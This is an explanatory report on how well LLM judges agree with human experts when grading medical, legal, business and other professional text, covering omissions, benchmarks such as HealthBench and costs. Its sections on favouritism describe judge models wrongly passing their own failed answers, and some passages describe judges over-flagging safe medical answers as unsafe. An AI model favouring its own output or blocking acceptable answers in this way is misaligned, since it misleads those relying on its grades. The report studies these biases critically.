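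The judge and the assistant both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share gaps in medical knowledge. Collaco and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the judge an additional clinical knowledge base. Some faulty responses were probably also easy to spot, since the category includes cases where the assistant couldn't answer because it had found no relevant information.

### Business judgement and empathy

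Clear criteria for a good business recommendation are harder to write. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers to 615 questions from business school cases, with rubrics drawn from the instructors' solutions. As a check, three people who had experience grading such cases wrote their own rubrics and graded a sample of answers before seeing the automated scores. The rank correlation between their scores and Gemini's was 0.54.

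This figure comes from only ten answers, each graded by all three people. Ten independent pairs of scores would give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Even 30 pairs, counting each person's score for each answer separately, would give about 0.2 to 0.75. The study therefore can't distinguish a good judge from a nearly useless one.

The graders also disagreed with each other. Two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other 47% of the time, compared with 40% for a grader and the judge. After seeing the judge's scores, the graders called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. This acceptance rate is weaker evidence of agreement, because people can accept a plausible grade that they wouldn't have given themselves.

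Average grades seem more dependable than single grades. When Patel and colleagues repeated the grading with two other judge models, all three judges ranked the tested systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for individual questions only 35% of the time.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared ratings by three LLMs, experts and crowd workers on 21 aspects of empathic communication, using a weighted kappa that counts large differences much more heavily than small ones. The median kappa was 0.60 between experts and LLMs, and 0.58 between experts. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the LLMs as almost as good as human experts and much better than non-experts.

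The kappas behind this median range from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 aspects. LLMs tended to agree with the experts on the aspects where the experts agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of kappas. For crowd workers, the correlation was only 0.17. A low kappa between an LLM and an expert may therefore mean that the question is vague or the quality being rated is hard to judge, so a team should check how well the experts agree with each other before attributing the low kappa to the LLM.

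### Do explicit criteria help?

Across these studies, judges seem to do better with explicit criteria, but the studies also differ in their models, texts and statistics, so comparisons within one study are more informative. In an experiment reported by Genovese and colleagues, five LLMs judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions on eight qualities, with three experts' ratings as the standard. On average, the LLMs matched the experts' median label for 99.0% of answers on grammar and 97.6% on fit with the scientific consensus, but for only 68.2% on missing content and 48.6% on empathy.

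The contrast arises partly because nearly all the answers fell into one category on some qualities. The weak result for missing content is still a concern because the warfarin summary fails by leaving content out.

More detailed instructions can also improve agreement on subjective qualities. In another study reviewed by Genovese and colleagues, LLMs rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online therapy sessions. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%. For GPT-4, the correlation on whether the two people liked each other rose by 76%. This may help explain why the LLMs did well in the study with 21 aspects of empathy but poorly when they had to give it a single label.

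Explicit criteria help only if they capture what makes a text good, as the poor results of the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* suggest.

### How experts set the standard

Four of these studies allow a comparison between the judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Study | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Estimated agreement with the panel | 0.69 | about 0.65 |
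| Zheng and colleagues | Macro-F1, GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Patel and colleagues | Scores within ten points | 40% | 47% |
| *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* | Median weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In each case, the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. This is a reasonable argument for using a judge if a team can afford only one expert per text. The argument is much weaker when the experts agree poorly, because a judge can match their level of agreement and still make different and more dangerous mistakes.

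Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine the experts' ratings. If there is only one expert, researchers treat that person's mistakes and personal preferences as correct. With several, they can use the median rating, the majority verdict or a consensus reached after discussion. A more lenient method counts the judge as right if it agrees with any of the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

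Consensus after discussion, which Collaco and colleagues used, is probably the best of these standards for detecting errors, because one physician can point out a problem that the other missed. A median would discard that observation. Reaching consensus costs more, though, and the most confident physician may dominate the discussion.

### The choice of texts

Collaco and colleagues tested their judge on the mix of responses that patients had actually received, about 28% of which were faulty. The judge caught 90.2% of faulty responses and wrongly flagged 5.4% of correct ones, so about 13% of the responses it flagged were correct. If the assistant improved until only 2% of its responses were faulty and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 75% of flagged responses would be correct.

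| Per 1,000 responses | 28% faulty | 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty responses flagged | 251 | 18 |
| Faulty responses missed | 27 | 2 |
| Correct responses flagged | 39 | 53 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 25% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The judge performs equally well in both columns, but most of its flags are wrong in the second because correct responses greatly outnumber faulty ones. A team that tests a judge on a set with many bad texts should recalculate these figures for the share of faulty texts it expects in use.

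Other studies selected their texts more heavily. The physicians who built the *ClinConsensus* cases dropped any case on which LLMs had met more than half the criteria. This made the cases harder and probably brought the numbers of met and unmet criteria closer together. The PDSQI-9 set included deliberately bad summaries.

Deliberate errors can make a test easy or hard, depending on how subtle they are. In the study with 1,080 answers, the researchers also wrote 35 answers that sounded plausible but contradicted the scientific consensus, and the LLMs caught almost all of them. But *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators fell from 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts to 0.24 on altered ones. A random sample of real output gives the best estimate of how often a judge will be right in practice, but it may contain too few serious errors to show whether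 the judge can catch them, so a team that wants to know both also needs a test with deliberate errors.

### The range across healthcare studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 134 studies published up to February 2026 that used an LLM judge for a healthcare task. It compared the judges' agreement with human experts on three common measures.

| Measure | Studies compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
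|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These medians are probably too high. Each is based on only a small part of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts had less reason to publish the result. The highest raw agreement came from scoring multiple-choice questions against medical guidelines, which is very different from judging a long summary. The review also cites a study of clinical summaries in which LLM judges were poor at detecting false statements and sometimes followed expert ratings less closely than BERTScore did. By contrast, Croxford and colleagues got good results on a similar kind of text.

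Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results for finance, law and biomedicine in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*. They had six LLMs label 1,000 items from five existing datasets and compared the answers with the labels human experts had agreed on. With a simple prompt, the four models without built-in reasoning matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Results varied greatly even within law, where the best model reached 86.5% on one dataset but none got above 47.5% on the other.

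Some of these findings contradict the hospital study. Models trained to reason were rarely significantly better here, whereas in the hospital study the reasoning model o3-mini clearly beat GPT-4o at scoring summaries. Discussion between models improved accuracy here but made the hospital judge worse. A team can't rely on either technique without testing it on its own task.

The study is weaker evidence about judging AI-written text, because the LLMs labelled existing documents. Tseng and colleagues also didn't measure how often a single expert would match the agreed labels, so it is unclear how poor 69% accuracy is.

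### Older judges and newer systems

Most of the judges in these studies were old by late 2026. GPT-4o was the most common judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, used in 34 of the 134 studies. The newest judges with reported agreement figures were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even Collaco and colleagues, whose patients used the assistant until August 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, as the judge. None of these studies tested a judge released in the second half of 2026.

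The existing results don't show steady progress in agreement with experts, though newer models may well agree more closely. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than an untrained Qwen3-8B, apparently because it was so strict. A more capable model can agree less with experts if it applies a different standard from theirs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest raw agreement in the review, on the difficult task of distinguishing four kinds of relation between medical terms.

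The systems that judges have to evaluate are also improving. Patel and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade Claude Fable 5, a much larger and newer model. Fable 5 scored 88.0%, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.4%. They suggest that Fable 5's training emphasized software engineering over business analysis. It may also be that a checklist based on the instructor's solution gives no credit for analysis that goes beyond it, or that the older judge failed to recognize better work.

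Experts could tell these explanations apart by comparing a sample of the two models' answers. A team that has kept its expert ratings can test a newer judge much more cheaply. At o3-mini's price of 5 cents per evaluation, running a new judge once on the 40 hospital test summaries would cost $2.

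## What automated judging misses: error analyses and studies of expert disagreement

An automated judge can agree with physicians on nine summaries out of ten and still pass every summary that omits a drug warning. To find a judge's mistakes, researchers compare its reasons with those of experts, or plant known errors in the text and count how many it detects.

### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

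Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field, on topics such as food allergies and anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. The experts and GPT-4 picked the better answer overall and on two narrower aspects, such as accuracy or clarity, and explained each choice.

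The team also tried an "expert persona", a prompt that told the judge to act as a dietitian or psychologist.

| Judge's agreement with experts | Dietitians | Dietitians, persona | Psychologists | Psychologists, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
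| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalization | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Guessing would score 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other on the overall preference 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so the judge scored below both groups even with the persona.

The differences between rows are less reliable than they look because each aspect had only about ten questions per field. The drop in clarity from 70% to 40% may come from three questions. The overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with counting agreement over the 25 questions. If so, adding the persona raised agreement by one question in each field.

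Ten lay users per field, recruited on Prolific, agreed with the automated judge 80% of the time. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from lay people's preferences. If so, comparing a judge only with lay raters will overstate its quality.

The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told someone with a few vague symptoms what condition they probably had. A dietitian objected that an answer promoted a ketogenic diet to someone with diabetes instead of explaining the dangers. Another psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry.

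The judge's explanations mostly repeated details from the question or the answers. It agreed with the experts that answers should refer people to a professional. However, it often overlooked harmful advice and tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The explanations are weak evidence of how it decided, because the team asked for them only after it had chosen.

Some LLM judges newer than GPT-4 have agreed with a panel of physicians about as closely as another physician would. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped little.

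### Missing facts

Automated judges are much better at noticing false statements than omissions. Fox and colleagues tested this on 495 pairs of notes from medical consultations. Each pair had a sound note and a copy with a fact removed, added or altered. The judge scored each note separately, and its accuracy was how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting half. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Eight versions of the judge were 79% to 94% accurate on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% accurate on missing ones.

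In daily use, there is no sound copy to compare with. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of sound notes, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Fox and colleagues think the problem is that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. When they told the judge to list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note, it flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of sound ones. This was a real improvement, but the judge still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes.

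The errors were planted, and the eight versions had to answer without reasoning first, so the results don't show the best a current model can do. The lead author works at Composo, whose production judge was also tested and scored 52% on missing facts.

A list of facts also doesn't show which ones matter. Two leading models that graded the importance of the same facts agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. After the team defined each grade, two models reached 0.66, although this comparison used a different pair of models and more facts. An outside clinician who applied the definitions to 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and differed by one grade on the other three. A hospital could therefore use some of its experts' time to define what counts as a critical omission, so that a warning like the pharmacist's gets the highest grade.

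Judges and experts can also agree that something is missing but disagree about what. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using two sets of answers to patients' questions. One set had 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, which clinicians had checked for harmful omissions. Three LLMs, each tried with several prompts, barely separated the complete answers from the incomplete ones. The chance that a judge scored a random complete answer above a random incomplete one (the AUC) ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, and guessing would give 0.5. Even with the judges' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

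Across both sets, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same reason 24.6% of the time and partly overlapping reasons another 45.2% of the time. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Adding only what the judge flagged would still leave out the clinician's warning.

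These percentages combine strong and weak judges. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, classified whether the reasons matched, and in the second set GPT-4.1 applied the clinicians' criteria. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but a team using a judge's feedback to improve a system should check the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts.

Automated judges can also be too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge rated 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, while the majority of three physicians rated 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that the physicians considered unsafe, but they agreed with only 15% of its flags. The judge in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scored AI health assistants almost a full level lower on safety than clinicians did. Such strict judges can still be useful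 as a first filter.

### Length and style

Szymanski and colleagues inferred their judge's preference for detail from its explanations and didn't measure it. The lawyers and LLM judges in *JudgmentBench* also tended to choose longer documents, but the longer documents may have been better.

DeLucia and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no evidence of a preference for longer answers on BiGGen Bench, a general benchmark with separate criteria for each question. Specific criteria may help prevent this preference, because a judge checking for one particular fact is less likely to reward extra material.

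Style is harder to separate from quality. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that consistently scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones, even when human raters preferred the human-written ones. The judge may have favoured the typical style of LLMs or the output of a model from its own family.

### Favouritism and shared errors

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured favouritism using only criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, and 1.5 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures 50% more often.

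| Judge | Coding tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On the coding tests, running the program shows whether it works, so taste can't explain the result. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the errors behind its high ratio of 20 were rare.

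On HealthBench's health conversations, most ratios were close to 1, and Llama judged its own responses more strictly than those of other models. Favouritism still shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own responses by about four points, which could change the order of leading models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to favouritism than criteria about accuracy.

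The HealthBench ratios use a majority vote of five LLMs as their standard and include no physicians' verdicts. Those five are all the models in the table except GPT-5. Because they helped set the standard, the ratios may understate their favouritism, and GPT-5 may be less unusual than it looks.

A judge can also accept its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. If a model miscalculates a dose, it may accept the same wrong dose from any other model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference.

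Self-preference is sometimes justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Models' harmful preference for their own worse answers persisted mainly on tasks they were bad at. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on an instruction-following test.

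A judge model that shows no favouritism can still have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the text. A model that lacks information about how dangerous the warfarin interaction is might leave the pharmacist's warning out of its summary, and would miss the omission when judging that summary. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns of this risk when one GPT model judges another's clinical text, but doesn't measure how often it happens. Running the same model several times wouldn't help, because each run would have the same gap.

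The usual remedy is to use judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote across five families reduced favouritism but didn't eliminate it. Judges from different companies may still judge alike, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. To look for shared errors, a team can have experts rate some of the texts that all the judges passed.

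### Faults that no criterion covers

A rubric can only penalize errors its writers anticipated. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, for example, Ghafouri (2026) edited 38 correct runs by AI agents that order tests and drugs in a simulated medical record. Each edit deleted the step in which the agent checks a laboratory result before placing an order, but left the order and the final answer unchanged. The benchmark's grader passed all 38 because its rules checked the order but not what the agent had looked up first.

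LLM judges that saw only the final answer couldn't detect the missing step, yet they flagged 56% of correct runs as faulty. They did much better when they also saw the agent's actions and the data it received. They caught 97% of the errors planted in the study when combined with a program that checked each step against fixed rules. But Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors, so this result doesn't show how well the combination would catch unanticipated faults.

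Medical training didn't make the judges more reliable. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, did worse than the general version of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, the medically trained OpenBioLLM also performed close to chance.

A written text can have the same kind of fault. For example, a summary could contain every item on a checklist but describe a treatment as current when the patient stopped it last week. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting form for studies with LLM judges, which includes questions about what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. The most direct way to find out what the criteria miss is to have a few experts read some texts without the rubric and note anything that worries them.

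### Where physicians disagree

All these tests treat experts' verdicts as correct, but experts often contradict each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades by 186 physicians. Each grade records whether an answer met one criterion, and the paper calls each combination of answer and criterion a case. There were 29,511 cases, and 94% had exactly two graders.

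The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two physicians grading at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the grades goes with each possible source.

| Source | Share of variation in grades |
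|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 81.8% includes both disagreement that depends on the case and ordinary differences in quality, because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The disagreement rate implies that about 60 of the 82 percentage points come from physicians grading the same case differently, and the other 22 from differences between cases.

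The small share for physicians means that few of them were generally strict or lenient. Removing the grades of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few unusual raters won't solve the problem. Better criteria may not help much either, because the criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in grades but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their rate of disagreement.

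Missing information made a clearer difference. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately recorded whether the patient's question involved any uncertainty. Disagreement was 13.2% when the question involved no uncertainty and 13.4% when medicine had no clear answer. It rose to 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or left out something important. For example, a parent might ask for a child's dose of a painkiller without giving the child's weight. One physician might accept a general range, while another might insist that the answer ask for the weight first.

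Researchers can reduce this kind of disagreement by writing fuller questions, but it explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of it may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently rather than from differences of opinion.

### How disagreement limits a judge's score

If two physicians give opposite grades, a judge can match only one of them. With two graders per case and disagreement on 22.5% of cases, the highest possible agreement with a single physician is

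77.5% + 22.5% / 2 = 88.75%

A judge that scored 85% on this measure would therefore be close to the maximum, even though it might look wrong on 15% of cases.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) treats physicians' agreement with each other as the upper limit for an automated judge. On HealthBench, that agreement ranged from a macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly suggest that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 is due more to disagreement among physicians than to a weakness of the model.

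With the same disagreement rate and 77% of criteria met, two physicians would score about 0.68 against each other, but a judge could reach about 0.86 by matching every unanimous verdict and answering "not met" on every split case. Disagreement between physicians therefore explains only part of GPT-4.1's shortfall, and the judge must also have contradicted some unanimous verdicts. A team can show how often this happens by reporting the judge's accuracy on unanimous cases separately.

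When experts are split, a single automated score hides their disagreement. Suppose an answer tells the parents of a feverish child to call their doctor in the morning. Half of the physicians accept this and half think the child should go to hospital tonight. If the judge marks the criterion as met, the system gets full credit, as if everyone had agreed. A hospital whose own physicians would send the child in that night could not see the problem from the score. The example is realistic, since disagreement was above average on emergency referrals, at 25.8%. Reporting the share of experts who accepted each answer would be more useful, but with two graders that share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

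### When the experts are wrong

The best argument for giving automated judges more weight is that experts also make plain mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught false statements and omissions at about the same rate. In another study, described by Genovese and colleagues, an LLM judge flagged an answer that wrongly included drugs that weren't for asthma, an error the human reviewers had missed.

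Experts can also be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a difficult category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. LLM judges can vary between runs too, but a team can rerun them cheaply and average the results.

Automated judges sometimes agree with clinicians more often than the clinicians agree with each other. In *PatientAgentBench*, the judge's score was within one level of the clinicians' for 80% of helpfulness ratings, while the clinicians were within one level of each other for 63%. On decisions about how urgently a patient needs care, the figures were 84% and 70%. But a one-level difference can still matter, and the judge was systematically stricter than the clinicians on urgency.

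The strongest claim for an automated judge over human raters comes from law. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs write headings for briefs to the US Supreme Court. One task was to summarize a section's argument in a heading, and another was to supply a heading missing from the table of contents. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the results from 1 to 5, following instructions based on legal writing guides.

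To check the judge, the team recruited people on Prolific who had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles. They had to pass a short test and earned about $13.70 an hour. Their ratings often disagreed, and some of their reasons were so generic or irrelevant that the team suspected they were using AI tools. One author with a relevant background then scored how fair each rating was, from 1 to 5.

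| Average fairness rating | Summarizing an argument | Supplying a missing heading |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Human assessors | 2.4 to 4.2 | 3.1 to 4.3 |

The team shuffled the ratings and paraphrased the reasons so that the author wouldn't know which came from the judge. But the author was on the team that wrote the judge's instructions, and may have preferred ratings that followed them closely. A lawyer from outside the team would have been better, and two would have shown whether lawyers agree on what is fair.

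The human assessors were also a weak comparison. A law-related degree and job don't make someone an appellate lawyer, and the study's pay probably attracted few appellate lawyers. Woo and colleagues therefore have some evidence that o3-mini outperformed poorly paid, lightly screened raters, but not that it outperformed the lawyers who write such briefs.

This matters for the main result, because the judge rated AI-written headings above those by Supreme Court lawyers. On briefs filed from February 2025, GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 and the lawyers' averaged 3.5. Favouritism between OpenAI models is unlikely to explain much of this gap, since in the main test the judge rated headings by Llama and Qwen almost as highly as GPT-4o's. The judge may prefer the way LLMs write in general, or the AI-written headings may be better. Experienced appellate lawyers could help decide between these explanations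 by comparing the headings without knowing who wrote them.

Experts' mistakes are easiest to find when several experts rate the same texts. In the study with the overly strict safety judge, one of the three physicians marked 87.8% of the 90 answers in one set as unsafe, after marking only 5.8% in another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The team excluded these ratings. The other two physicians agreed with each other on 97.1% of the answers they could judge. Their ratings also revealed the main judge's error. They could judge 46 of the answers that the main judge had marked unsafe and a second LLM judge had marked safe, and they rated all 46 safe.

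## How working benchmarks divide the work between experts and LLM judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, and its users want scores within days of a new model's release. Few groups of experts can read thousands of answers that quickly. Most benchmarks of professional work therefore use experts mainly at the start, to write the tasks and a rubric for each, and then use an LLM judge to apply the rubrics to every new model's answers.

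### Spreading the experts' cost over many models

The saving depends on how many models are evaluated with the same rubrics. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert spent 10 to 20 hours on each of its 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total. This included writing the task and 15 to 60 criteria, and judging three models' answers. At $100 an hour, 1,200 hours of this work would cost $120,000. Running the benchmark on a model costs about $12.

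If an expert needed 30 minutes to check each of these multi-page answers against its criteria, checking all 80 answers from a model would take 40 hours and cost $4,000.

Cost per model = cost of writing / number of models + cost of judging one model

| Models tested | With an LLM judge | With experts as judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,012 | $124,000 |
| 10 | $12,012 | $16,000 |
| 40 | $3,012 | $7,000 |
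| 1,000 | $132 | $4,120 |

The LLM judge cuts the cost of evaluating a single model by only 3%, because nearly all the money is spent on writing. With 40 models, roughly the number Wang and colleagues tested, it cuts the cost by 57%.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations in which a patient or a health professional asks for help. To judge the next reply, 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that deducts eight points: "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose".

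Scoring takes three steps:

1. The model under test writes the next reply in the conversation.
2. GPT-4.1 decides, for each criterion, whether the reply meets it.
3. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the reply meets, and divides by the highest possible total.

Suppose the warfarin conversation has two other criteria, which give seven points for asking when the patient missed the dose and five for advising a call to the clinic. A reply that does both but also recommends the double dose scores (7 + 5 − 8) / 12, or 33%, even though it could cause serious bleeding. A model can therefore have a respectable average over 5,000 conversations despite giving a number of dangerous replies.

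OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same replies. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, agreeing with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though the physicians disagreed among themselves in more than a fifth of cases. But they graded replies on only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. Nearly all of the 48,562 criteria apply to just one conversation each, and the test didn't cover those. GPT-4.1 may do better on them, since many require one specific fact, but the test doesn't show whether it does.

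### The same grader on Google's AI Overviews

Anyone can reuse HealthBench's criteria without hiring a physician. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. GPT-4.1 checked the overviews against 41,180 criteria, and they earned 38.2% of the available points. On questions where the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained one.

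The researchers had no clinical training, so they relied on OpenAI's test of the grader and partly repeated it. On 3,000 of the examples physicians had already graded, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. This reproduced OpenAI's result but didn't test GPT-4.1 on AI Overviews, because the 3,000 examples are chatbot replies written for HealthBench. Overviews are a different kind of text, averaging 283 words and often combining text from several websites.

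The same study shows why a fresh check matters. Agnoli and colleagues used another automated classifier to check whether the overviews' statements matched their cited sources, and they coded 100 statements by hand. They disagreed with the classifier on 19, and in 16 of those it had wrongly rejected a supported statement, so they could correct their estimate. They had no hand-coded sample for medical accuracy, so they would not have noticed a similar bias in GPT-4.1's verdicts.

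The figure for harmful claims is especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Suppose that 10% of the overviews contained the harmful claim, and that GPT-4.1 caught 85% of those but flagged 15% of the harmless ones. It would flag 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22% of all the overviews, more than double the true rate. These error rates are invented, but physicians could measure the real ones by reading a few hundred overviews.

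### Rubrics for law, finance and science

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies HealthBench's design to law and finance. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all held a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. A second expert reviewed each task. An independent expert judged the finished criteria and accepted 93.9% of them.

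The team ran 20 models three times each. If every run used every criterion, the LLM judge gave about 1.16 million verdicts. At 30 seconds per verdict, experts would have needed nearly 10,000 hours.

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had three LLMs and two experts grade answers to 101 of the tasks.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with experts | Macro-F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
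| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Haiku, the newest of the three models, agreed least. This comparison used the benchmark's own task-specific criteria, so it is better evidence for an LLM judge than HealthBench's test.

*ProfBench*'s experts agreed far more closely. When two more experts regraded 1,127 verdicts, the three-way agreement had a kappa of 0.912, probably in part because the criteria are very specific. One requires an answer to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which leaves little room for opinion. Such criteria take work to write, and reviewers marked 41.4% of *ProfBench*'s as needing improvement at some stage.

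Wang and colleagues also measured whether a judge favours one company's models. For each of the three models that wrote the answers, they calculated how much more often the judge marked a criterion as met than the experts did. The bias index is the gap between the highest and lowest of these figures. If a judge is six points too generous to one model, one point too generous to the second and one point too strict with the third, its index is 7. They subtracted the index from the judge's macro-F1, so a macro-F1 of 80 would become 73. The index doesn't measure general leniency, so a judge that is ten points too generous to every model has an index of 0.

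Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge after this adjustment, scoring 78.2 points at a cost of $41.46 for the full set of verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, scored within 1.5 points of it and cost $0.50. More reasoning before the verdict usually improved agreement with the experts, but it also made most judges more lenient toward answers by OpenAI's o3. For a team on a small budget, the cheaper judge seems the better choice, since the team could spend the savings on more expert grades.

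### GDPval: professionals as the main judges

OpenAI kept experts as the main judges for GDPval, a benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with the file they had delivered (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Tasks might require a legal memo, a spreadsheet or, for a sound technician, a stage plan for a band. Fixed criteria don't capture the appearance and format of such files well, and both matter.

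For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's files with the original professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's output sometimes included its name. Each model attempted every task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

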